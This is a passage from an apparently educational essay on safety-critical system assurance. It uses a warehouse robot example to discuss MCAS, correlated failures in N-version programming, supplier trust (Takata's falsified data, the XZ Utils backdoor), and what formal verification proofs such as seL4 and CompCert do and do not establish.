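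Boeing did test how pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the tests. Engineers moved the stabilizer in a flight simulator as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that triggered MCAS on the real flights. That fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. NTSB found that three crews, including the one that flew the Lion Air aircraft safely on the flight before its crash, responded in different ways, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. KNKT found that the simulator tests did not cover the largest movement MCAS could command, but Boeing told NTSB that they did.

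Boeing was responsible for justifying its assumption, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for reviewing it. NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond appropriately, without clearly telling manufacturers to consider several alerts at once. KNKT also found that Boeing had not submitted required documents about a change to MCAS, and that the FAA had not adequately supervised the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes an international panel's finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents the FAA received.

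Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It also limited MCAS to one nose-down command each time the angle of attack rises too high, and made sure pilots can always overcome that command by pulling on the control column.

### Failures that parts share

Duplicate hardware, such as a second sensor, often protects well because two parts rarely wear out at the same moment, but a shared cause can still make both fail. In their work on redundant software, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

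Duplicating a program is even less useful, because identical copies contain the same mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams instead write different programs for the same task. The system runs the programs together and follows the majority, or goes to a safe state if two programs disagree. As with the robot's two detectors, the benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently.

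Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million further cases and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already undergone several million tests.

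Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. The versions' individual failure rates imply that, if failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, and in two of those cases eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than average. Version 8 failed 323 times and version 20 failed 936 times, so if their failures were independent, we would expect them to fail together less than once. But version 20 failed every time version 8 did, although the students who wrote them attended different universities. A system that needed only one of these versions to be right would have failed as often as version 8 alone.

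Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student forgot one of the possible arrangements. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's arithmetic had limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on these points, so they attributed the faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic.

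The experiment covered one problem, with programs of about 1,000 lines or fewer, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the most experienced programmer of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others, so inexperience is probably not the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong, so two versions could fail on the same case with different wrong answers, which a comparison might detect. They concluded that multiple versions may still be useful, but that nobody should calculate their reliability by assuming they fail independently.

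### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation a year earlier. They defined an input's difficulty as the chance that a newly developed version will fail on it. Some inputs may be hard for almost every team, even if the teams never communicate.

Suppose two teams build person detectors for the robot. In 95% of demands the person is in clear view, and neither detector ever misses. In the other 5% the person is crouching behind a pallet, and each detector has a 1 in 6 chance of missing them.

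| Demand | Share of demands | One detector misses | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in clear view | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Person crouching behind a pallet | 5% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 |
| All demands | 100% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 720 |

For any particular crouching person, the detectors fail independently, so the chance of both missing is 1/6 × 1/6. But if the first detector misses someone, that person must have been crouching. The chance that the second one also misses then rises from 1 in 120 to 1 in 6.

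The previous section's figure of 1 in 14,400 assumed independence, and the true figure here is 20 times higher. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives the general result:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Here, that is 1/14,400 + 19/14,400 = 1/720. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless all inputs are equally hard, the variance is positive, and separately developed versions will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

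Using different methods can help more than using different teams. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to cover versions whose developers find different inputs difficult. If a camera has trouble in the dark and a laser scanner has trouble with reflective clothing, the two may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The question is topical again because AI models can now write programs cheaply. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to generate many versions from one specification. Versions written by the same model may well share its weaknesses, so the low cost does not make it any easier to assume that they will fail independently.

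### Adding interactions to the argument

A defender of decomposition can reply that safety arguments can also cover interactions, as Kelly's modular safety cases do. The robot company can add a claim that the load stays in place during an emergency stop, and test it with the tallest permitted stack. It can also add a claim about how often both detectors miss the same person, based on tests of the two together.

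A contract can also cover the people who operate a system. Jackson recommends that when a system depends on how its operators behave, engineers should count them as a component and design their procedures as part of the system. A contract for the 737 MAX's pilots would have stated the training and information they needed, and how quickly they would then correct an unintended movement. Engineers could have tested whether pilots met it while facing all the alerts that a faulty sensor produces. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of all these alerts when their safety assessments rely on an immediate and correct response from pilots.

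Tests of the whole system can reveal an interaction that nobody has listed. If the technicians had repeated the leg test on Mars Polar Lander with the correct wiring, they might have found the flaw even without suspecting it. JPL's board recommended testing a spacecraft as it will fly, and deliberately introducing faults to find the software's limits. But these tests cover only the conditions that engineers try, so the robot company would not discover the sliding boxes if it always tested the robot empty.

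This reply is partly convincing. Engineers had identified the dangerous event before both accidents. JPL's experts had listed a false touchdown signal, but then accepted the contractor's description of the software. Boeing had considered an unintended activation of MCAS, but accepted a test that left out most of the alerts. Better evidence might have prevented both accidents.

Leveson's objection also concerns how organisations divide up work. Before the landing, the mechanical engineers knew about the false signals and the programmers knew how the software stored them, but apparently nobody put the two facts together. Each claim about an interaction needs someone responsible for it who has access to both sides and enough time to investigate. JPL supervised the contractor with a team of about ten people, and much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week.

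Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the commands that control the whole system. For each command, analysts ask whether harm could follow if the system gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or not long enough. For Mars Polar Lander, they would have asked what could make the engines shut down too early. The method leads analysts to consider interactions from the beginning, but they still have to think of the possible causes, and JPL's experts had already asked much the same question with a fault tree.

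Rushby holds that an assurance case must establish that the hazard analysis was complete. Engineers cannot do this by examining every combination of components. A system of 100 components has 4,950 pairs, and some hazards arise only when three or more components interact, so someone has to judge which combinations to examine.

Two teams can roughly estimate how many hazards remain by searching for them separately. Suppose one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. Together they have found 23. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 in total, including two that neither team has found. But this calculation assumes the teams' searches are independent. If some hazards are hard for everyone to imagine, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest, both teams will tend to miss the same ones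 and the true number will be higher.

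## When is trust in a supplier a good reason for confidence in a component?

The company that builds the example robot buys its brake unit from a supplier, and the unit is allowed to fail on at most 20 in a million demands. Suppose the unit contains a small program that controls how hard the brake grips. The company cannot read the program, and the supplier has little reason to show it to a customer who buys a few dozen units. The company must therefore decide how far to rely on what others tell it about the brake.

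People call all of this "trust in the supplier", but it can rest on quite different things:

| What the company has | What it learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's reputation | Earlier customers were satisfied | Whether this model is as good, and whether those customers used theirs in the same way |
| Records of how the supplier developed the brake | Which reviews and tests took place | How many faults got past them |
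| A certificate from a third party | An outside assessor judged that the work followed a standard | What the assessor examined, and how closely |
| A contract that gives access to designs, test data and fault reports | Details that it can check | Whether the details are true and complete, until it does check |
| A safety manual | The loads, speeds and temperatures that the supplier had in mind | Whether the brake works under those conditions |

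Reputation is weak evidence about rare failures. A brake that acts 10 times a day acts 3,650 times a year. Even if it failed ten times as often as the robot's failure budget allows, a customer would have about an even chance of seeing no failure in that year, and would then probably recommend it.

Trust in a supplier is a good reason for confidence in a component when the supplier's claim covers the buyer's intended use and someone other than the supplier has had a real chance to find out if the claim is false. The items in the table help to the extent that they meet these two conditions.

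### Three routes for existing software

IEC 61508, the standard that defines the SILs, allows engineers to use software that someone wrote before the safety system existed. They must follow one of three routes, or a combination. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors, lists the evidence to look for in each case:

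- Route 1S: the supplier developed the software in line with IEC 61508, at the SIL that the new system needs.
- Route 2S: the software is proven in use, meaning that its record of operation supports the claim.
- Route 3S: the supplier did not follow the standard, and an assessor examines the software and its development afterwards.

Route 2S requires the supplier to have records of how many copies are actually running, so licences sold in bulk do not count if nobody can trace them. The supplier must also allow for faults that customers do not report when estimating the true number. The new use must resemble the old ones. If the supplier adds together the operating hours of several versions, it must justify treating them as one.

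Route 3S is for software without enough operating history for Route 2S. Engineers specify what the software must do in its new application as precisely as they would for a new program, then review and test all the code. They must also show that functions the new system does not need cannot interfere with it. A buyer can hardly do this without the source code, so Route 3S usually depends on the supplier's cooperation.

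A program may need more than one route, depending on its history. In the Association's example, an old release qualifies through years of use. An assessor examines the changes made since that release under Route 3S, and the supplier follows the standard for all later changes.

Whichever route they take, the engineers need a safety manual for the software. It should state the exact version, the hardware it runs on, the assumptions behind its safe use, the known problems and the rules the integrator must follow. Someone must also have evidence for each claim in the manual. If the software has a certificate, the assessor checks that it covers the same version and compatible hardware. The certificate may not cover a part the integrator needs, such as the software that handles network messages.

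### What a certificate covers

In *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, Guerra and Hinde examine how useful a certificate is to a nuclear plant. Plants buy devices that contain small programs, such as temperature sensors and radiation monitors. Each plant buys only a few, so manufacturers have little incentive to support a detailed assessment for every customer. A certificate is attractive because one assessor can examine the device on behalf of all the customers.

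However, the assessor mostly examines how the manufacturer developed the device. According to Guerra and Hinde, nobody has demonstrated that software developed to IEC 61508 fails as rarely as its SIL implies. The standard requires at least 70% confidence in the failure-rate data for hardware, but it sets no such figure for software.

A certificate can also hide assumptions about how the buyer will use the device. To work out what share of a device's failures are safe, an assessor must first decide which state is safe. For the robot's brake, the obvious choice is "applied", so the assessor would count clamping on loss of power as a safe failure. But the robot with the tall stack of boxes hurt someone because it stopped suddenly. The assessor also has to assume an operating temperature, which may not match the warehouse's. The buyer may not see any of these assumptions, because a certificate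 typically gives the device's name, version, standard and level, and the supporting reports seldom explain how the assessor reached each conclusion.

Guerra and Hinde work for Adelard, a consultancy that makes its own assessments of such devices. They report that Adelard has found significant weaknesses in the development processes of systems with SIL 3 certificates. They do not say how often this happened or whether the weaknesses had led to dangerous faults, and Adelard has a commercial interest in closer assessment. A manufacturer, Rosemount, offers some support, describing Adelard's assessment as one of the most rigorous it had experienced. The auditors had asked for proof that its engineers followed their processes and that the processes worked. Guerra and Hinde say that other manufacturers with SIL certificates typically react the same way.

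They recommend checking the development process, testing the device's behaviour and searching for its weaknesses together, because what each one finds can guide the others. For example, if the brake supplier has no record of reviewing the code that controls timing, the robot company knows to test the timing with particular care.

Nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries take a similar position. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) accepts a certificate as useful evidence but not as a demonstration of safety, because the certificate is not specific to the plant. The certificate must state its assumptions and limits, and the plant's operator must identify every difference between the certified device and the one it will use. The operator and the regulator must be able to read the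 detailed certification report. The operator needs enough expertise to judge the evidence, since certification "is not an acceptable substitute for competence of the licensee".

For the most critical systems, the task force says that existing software must undergo the same assessment of the finished product as newly written software. A supplier's good reputation or good process therefore does not remove the need to examine the software itself.

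### From a development process to a failure rate

Records of a careful process would be more useful if we could derive a failure rate from them. Guerra and Hinde describe a way to calculate one, starting with an estimate of how many faults remain in the program.

Developers introduce faults when they write the requirements, design the program and write the code. Each later review or test is a barrier that catches some of the faults still present. Suppose developers introduce R faults at one stage, and later barriers catch shares D₁, D₂ and so on of those that reach them. The number that remains is:

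R × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × …

Engineers do this for each stage and add up the results to get N, the total number of remaining faults. They use separate shares for different kinds of fault, because testing a single module is good at finding coding mistakes but poor at finding mistakes in the requirements.

The next step is to turn N into a failure rate. In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield showed how to do this without knowing how often each fault causes a failure. They repeated the derivation in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002).

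Take a fault that causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it causes none during a period of use T is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. If it does cause a failure, the developers find the fault and remove it. On average, the fault therefore adds λe^(−λT) to the failure rate afterwards. A fault that often causes failures will almost certainly be gone by then, and one that hardly ever causes them adds little. The worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/T, where the fault adds 1/(eT). For N faults:

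average failure rate ≤ N/(eT), or mean time between failures ≥ eT/N

For a small example with invented numbers, suppose the brake's program has 2,000 lines and its developers introduced 20 faults per 1,000 lines, or 40 in total. Reviews catch half of them, which leaves 20. Module tests catch 60% of these, which leaves 8, and acceptance tests catch 75% of those, which leaves 2. The supplier then runs the brakes through 100,000 stops under realistic conditions and corrects any fault that appears. Counting T in demands gives:

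2 ÷ (2.718 × 100,000) ≈ 0.0000074

The program should therefore cause no more than about 7 failures in a million demands on average, or one in every 136,000. The brake's allowance is 20 in a million, which leaves about 13 for its mechanical and electrical parts.

If the program had 20,000 lines, the same process would leave 20 faults, and the bound would rise to 74 failures in a million. Guerra and Hinde also object to certificates because the checks that IEC 61508 requires do not depend on a program's length. Both brakes could therefore have the same certificate, even though the longer program would probably contain ten times as many faults.

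The calculation is valid only if the pattern of use stays the same, different faults cause failures on different occasions, and removing one fault does not affect the others. The developers must also notice every failure and correct its cause at once. If a fault typically caused three failures before anyone corrected it, the bound would triple to 22 in a million, which is more than the whole brake is allowed.

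The bound is also an average, which is easy to miss in Guerra and Hinde's shorter account. If both remaining faults were of the worst kind, each would cause 10 failures in a million demands, and there would be about a 14% chance that neither had caused a failure during the 100,000 stops. The program alone would then use up the brake's allowance.

N is the weakest part of the calculation. If each barrier caught ten percentage points fewer faults than the supplier believes, about four would remain instead of two, and the bound would double. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that it is hard to be sure an estimate of N is accurate. Guerra and Hinde suggest using industrial data to check whether the techniques in a standard are enough to achieve the reliability it implies, but know of no evidence that they are. For now, the model is most useful for showing a buyer what to ask: how long the program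 is, what share of faults each check has caught in the past, and what the supplier did about the failures it saw.

### Takata's test reports

All of this assumes the supplier's records are true. Takata, a Japanese company, was the world's second-largest supplier of airbag systems in 2015. An airbag's inflator burns propellant to fill the bag, and if the propellant burns too quickly, the inflator can explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, exploding Takata inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and allegedly injured at least 400 more. Carmakers have had to recall about 67 million of the airbags.

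Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, it admitted that from about 2000 to 2015 it had given carmakers false test data. In emails, executives called removing or altering bad results "XX-ing". One wrote in 2005 that they had "no choice" but to send a carmaker manipulated data.

The carmakers had received test results from three stages. Takata's US subsidiary tested the design, then units from the production line, and later regular samples from mass production. Because the same company carried out all these tests and reported the results, its dishonesty could affect the evidence from every stage.

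Takata and Honda, its biggest customer, eventually hired Brian O'Neill, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, to audit the data. In IndustryWeek's *Honda Audit Finds Takata Engineers Manipulated Air-Bag Test Data* (2016), O'Neill describes "selective editing", in which engineers left out some results to make the inflators' performance look more consistent.

A carmaker could have looked for this much earlier by asking for the original measurements and comparing them with the reports. The plea agreement later required Takata to make such comparisons regularly, keep test data for at least five years in a form nobody could alter, and ensure that the units it tested were typical of those it sold. A carmaker could also have sent inflators from its own deliveries to an independent laboratory for testing.

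Even honest reports might not have been enough, because a new inflator could pass a test and become dangerous years later. NHTSA found that the propellant breaks down after long exposure to heat and humidity. Honda (2016) reported that the first phase of the audit had found more manipulated data, but none that concealed an additional risk of rupture. This phase covered only inflators in Honda and Acura cars in the US that were not yet under recall in October 2015. In the plea agreement, which also covers other carmakers, Takata admitted that some of the data it withheld included ruptures. Carmakers therefore needed true results, but they also had to ask whether anyone had tested inflators after ten years in a hot, humid place.

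The carmakers also had warnings from sources other than Takata. Safety Research & Strategies (2017) cites a report that engineers at a rival supplier, Autoliv, had examined the propellant in the late 1990s and rejected it as too dangerous. Honda knew of 11 ruptures by 2009. Carmakers continued to buy the inflators, which cost several dollars less than competitors' inflators. Safety Research & Strategies objects to the plea agreement's description of the carmakers as victims and concludes that they should have dropped Takata by 2009 at the latest. This seems right at least for Honda, since reports of exploding inflators in its own cars were stronger evidence than anything in a supplier's test report. A buyer can guard against keeping a part too long by deciding in advance how many failures, and of what kind, will make it stop using the part.

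### The XZ Utils backdoor

Takata's customers at least had a contract with a known company, whereas integrators who use open-source software often rely on volunteers they have never met. For example, many Linux systems include XZ Utils, a free package for compressing data. Its code can run as part of the program that lets administrators log in to a computer remotely.

On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024) revealed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had hidden a backdoor, code that gives an attacker secret access, in the xz package. *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of such attacks, attributes it to a maintainer who had gained that position through a long effort to subvert the project.

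The backdoor was in two pieces. According to an advisory from the software company Red Hat, quoted by TechTarget, the project's public repository contained the harmful code in a dormant form. The instruction that added it to the finished program appeared only in the archives that the project released for download, so anyone who read only the repository would not have seen the whole attack.

The usual reasons for trusting a supplier did not protect users from the backdoor in XZ Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The maintainer had built a good reputation as part of the attack. A digital signature can confirm that a release comes from its maintainer, but here the maintainer was the attacker. IEC 61508's insistence on matching the exact version mattered because years of trouble-free use were evidence for earlier versions, not for these two.

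An integrator could have built the package from the repository instead of the archive, which would have left the harmful code dormant. Comparing the two would have been harder, because such archives normally contain some automatically generated files that the repository lacks. The integrator would have had to regenerate those files and examine any remaining differences. Neither precaution would stop a maintainer who put the whole attack in the repository, though other people would then have a better chance of noticing it.

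Behavioural tests could also have helped. Freund had noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was giving warnings. An integrator who compared each new version's speed and memory use with the last one's might have seen the same signs. Freund was using Debian sid, the development version of a Linux distribution, so an integrator who waited a couple of months before adopting new releases would have avoided this backdoor. However, waiting also delays the security fixes in new releases.

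A compression package is safety-critical if it shares a computer with the robot's stop controller and no partitioning protects the controller, because a malicious version of the package could disable the controller. Few engineers would have put such a package on a list of safety-critical parts.

### A legal duty to check components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some checks on suppliers compulsory. It sets security requirements for most products that contain software and can connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers of these products must exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, so that the components do not compromise the product's cybersecurity. This duty also covers free and open-source components that nobody supplies commercially, such as XZ Utils.

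The Act's introductory text gives examples of what a manufacturer might do, depending on the risk. It can check whether a component has the CE marking that shows conformity with EU rules, whether it receives regular security updates, and whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it. It can also run its own security tests. Of these measures, only the manufacturer's own tests might have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor. The package received regular updates, and one of them introduced the backdoor. No database listed the backdoor until Freund had found it.

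Manufacturers must also keep a list of the software components in each product, which would help them respond once someone discovers a problem. But the list only needs to include top-level components, and XZ Utils often enters a product as part of another package, so a manufacturer that did the minimum might not have known it was affected. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in its own product.

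The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the timetable adopted then, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, and the due-diligence duty and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The due-diligence duty concerns cybersecurity, so the robot company could fulfil it for the brake's program and still not know whether the brake can stop a loaded robot within 2 metres.

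## What does formal validation of a component establish, and what does it assume?

The robot company must take much about the brake on trust, but it can check its own proof about the stop controller. A proof can cover every possible input, including inputs no tester would think to try. But it covers only what the engineers have described mathematically, so the company must support the rest of its claim in other ways.

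Suppose the controller checks for a signal from the detector every 0.01 seconds. The engineers want to prove that once the controller has received a signal, it keeps commanding the brake until someone resets it. They first show that this is true when the controller starts, because it has not yet received a signal. They then show that if it is true before a check, it is still true afterwards. It is therefore true after any number of checks, which no series of tests could establish. Engineers call such a statement an invariant. They usually write the proof for a program called a proof assistant, which checks every step and rejects any that does not follow.

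### From a need to a working machine

Between the company's wish to protect people and a working controller, there are several steps at which something can go wrong:

| Step | For the stop controller | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Need to specification | "Do not hit people" becomes "command the brake within 0.05 seconds of a signal" | Hazard analysis, review, and tests of the specification |
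| Specification to design | The design meets the specification | Proof |
| Design to code | The program follows the design | Proof, or review and tests |
| Code to machine code | The compiler translates the program correctly | A verified compiler, a proof about its output, or tests |
| Machine code to behaviour | The processor and wiring work as expected | Hardware tests, and use within the stated operating limits |

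The company's proof covers only the step from specification to design. If a programmer then makes a mistake in the code, the proof is still valid but the robot may not stop. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) says that this gap between the last description engineers analyse and the actual code is usually the most significant way in which formal verification is incomplete. Rushby recommends extending the proof as far as practicable and also testing the finished program. Engineers can generate these tests automatically from the most detailed formal description.

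Rushby sees the step from need to specification as the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Even when engineers understand the need, they may express it wrongly in a formal language. Researchers used software to analyse specifications written in the formal language Z, including some from industry, and found flaws in most of them. Engineers can find such mistakes by trying to prove properties that should follow from the specification. If they cannot prove that every signal leads to a brake command, for example, the specification may be missing something.

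### What the seL4 proofs cover

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls how programs use the processor and memory. The developers of one kernel, seL4, have proved that in every verified configuration, its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some configurations, they have also proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that, without authorisation, the kernel does not let one program change another's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its secrets. The robot's controller needs this kind of partitioning if it shares a computer with other software.

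seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which these results depend:

- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines of low-level code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- **Hardware:** the hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- **Hardware management:** the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of data from memory, and its records of where programs' data are stored.
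- **Boot code:** about 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a correct initial state.
- **Virtual memory:** the developers have identified every condition that the kernel must meet for its own use of memory to work normally. The proof assistant does not check that they found them all.
- **Direct memory access:** devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or do not misbehave.
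- **Side channels:** the hardware model includes every route by which information could leak. The developers know that this is false, since the model leaves out timing, so their proof of confidentiality covers only the routes in the model.

The proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof assistant has checked them correctly. The developers consider these two assumptions much less likely to cause problems than the items in the list.

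A company that uses seL4 has to show that these assumptions hold, just as it would for the assumptions in a supplier's contract. Suppose the robot's camera can write images directly into memory. A faulty camera driver could then overwrite the controller's data, even though the kernel's proof is valid. The company would have to verify the driver as well, or use a camera without direct memory access.

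The developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since they completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code. They still run hundreds of tests after every change, including some that check that the specification describes what they intended. This is the developers' own record, but outside researchers have found a similar pattern in other verified software.

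### Testing a verified compiler

A faulty compiler can introduce an error into a correct program without warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, to look for such faults (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). The programs don't depend on operations whose effect the C standard leaves open, so each has only one correct result.

Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for any output that differed from the majority. This method would fail if most compilers made the same mistake. In their tests, no two unrelated compilers ever produced the same wrong output, although student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Yang and colleagues think the compilers' errors differed because most of the faults were in stages that different compilers carry out in quite different ways.

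Three years of testing 11 compilers produced reports of more than 325 faults. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Several were in routine use for safety-critical devices.

CompCert, one of the 11 compilers that Yang and colleagues tested, came with a proof that much of its translation was correct. They found six faults that made it produce wrong code, all in its first stage, which the proof did not cover. Two more faults came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert sometimes produced a number too large to fit, but the assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the error.

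Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in its verified middle stages, though they found such errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. Their program generator, Csmith, did not produce programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result is little evidence of how CompCert handles those. Partly because of their reports of bugs in the first stage, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover some of it.

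### Faults in three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and follows a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, and tested how the systems coped with problems such as repeated messages and interrupted disk writes. They found 16 faults:

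| Where the faults lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Chapar's design assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a type of message that can get lost or arrive twice |
| Specification | 2 | Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable IronFleet's protection against carrying out a request twice, and the program still passed verification |
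| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the program searching for the proof had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | Fonseca and colleagues looked for such faults for more than eight months |

IronFleet's developers did not consider the gap in their specification a fault, and said they had known about it. They had set out to prove linearizability, a strong consistency guarantee that, as they understood it, does not include protection against repeated requests. But a user who expected that protection could have relied on a proof that did not cover it.

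Fonseca and colleagues traced one of the 11 faults in the first row to code generated from a verified function. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The proof covered the function's results but not how much memory it would need to produce them.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of fault reports for four systems without such proofs and counted 555 faults, 12 of them in the protocols. These systems were larger and had many more features than the verified ones, so the totals do not show how much safer verification makes a system. But all four had protocol faults, while a long, deliberate search found none in the verified systems.

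In both studies, the faults lay outside the proof or at its edges, so testing is most useful there. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the specifications, the verification tools and the code around the proof, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 faults.

### From a proof to a failure rate

The robot's budget allows the controller to fail on 1 demand in 100,000, but a proof does not give a failure rate. Rushby's 2009 paper connects proof to failure rates using the statistician Bev Littlewood's idea of perfect software, which will never fail however long people use it. Software that meets its specification can still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong, as it was for the A320's reverse thrust.

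Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can give a probability that it is. A perfect program never fails, so:

P(program fails) = P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect)

If the assessor knows nothing about how often an imperfect program would fail, the cautious assumption is that it always fails. The chance of failure is then no greater than the chance that the program is imperfect. To meet the controller's allowance in this way, the assessor would have to be 99.999% sure that the controller is perfect.

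Rushby suggests that a careful assessor might reduce the chance of an error in the formal statements to about 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the analysis missed something important to about the same. The chance that the proof software accepted a false proof could be 1 in 100,000 or less. Together these come to 21 in 100,000, which is 21 times the controller's allowance. The company could still meet the allowance by showing, perhaps with tests, that even an imperfect controller would fail on no more than 1 demand in 21.

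These figures are Rushby's judgement, and they leave out the risk that the requirements are wrong. Rushby ranks faulty proof software as the smallest concern. Fonseca and colleagues' results partly support this ranking, because none of the serious tool faults they found was in the parts that reason about proofs. But a build tool that reports success after a crash can do as much harm, so the company should also check that its tools reject a program it knows to be wrong.

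### When a simple component backs up a complex one

The probability of perfection is especially useful for a system with two channels, meaning two components that can each make it safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, took the idea from the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was perfect, but the backup was simple enough to make that claim plausible.

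Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

Suppose we know A's pfd, pA, and the probability that B is imperfect, pB. Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. We can therefore multiply the two probabilities:

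P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

This step is not valid for two ordinary channels because, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, they tend to fail on the same hard demands. Here, A's failure may still be evidence of a hard demand, but that does not affect whether B is perfect. The bound holds even if an imperfect B fails every time A does.

A finished program is already either perfect or imperfect. To interpret pB, the probability that it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same task. The probability is the share of those programs that would be imperfect.

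The result holds only if either channel can make the system safe without the other and the two share as little equipment as possible. A's pfd must also apply to the demands that the system will meet in use. "Imperfect" must cover any fault in B's design that could cause a dangerous failure, including a wrong specification. A valid proof therefore doesn't establish that B is perfect, because the program can still fail if its specification is wrong. Random hardware faults need a separate calculation.

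In practice, an assessor does not know pA or pB and may form linked beliefs about them. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor will worry that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some shared cause defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + pA × pB

Suppose the robot company adds a more elaborate second controller, and either controller can command the brake. Tests support a pfd of 1 in 1,000 for the new one. An assessor gives the simple, verified controller a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect and sets C at 1 in 100,000. These are the values from Littlewood and Rushby's own example:

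0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

The product alone exactly meets the controllers' allowance of 0.00001, but C doubles the total. A better proof about the simple controller could reduce only the product. To reduce C, the company would need to look for causes that affect both controllers, such as a wrong idea of when the robot needs to stop. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could justify a C as low as 1 in 10 million for shared faults alone. They chose the higher figure of 0.00001 to also cover the links between the assessor's beliefs, and they note that Britain's nuclear guidance recommends 0.00001 as the limit for claims about shared causes.

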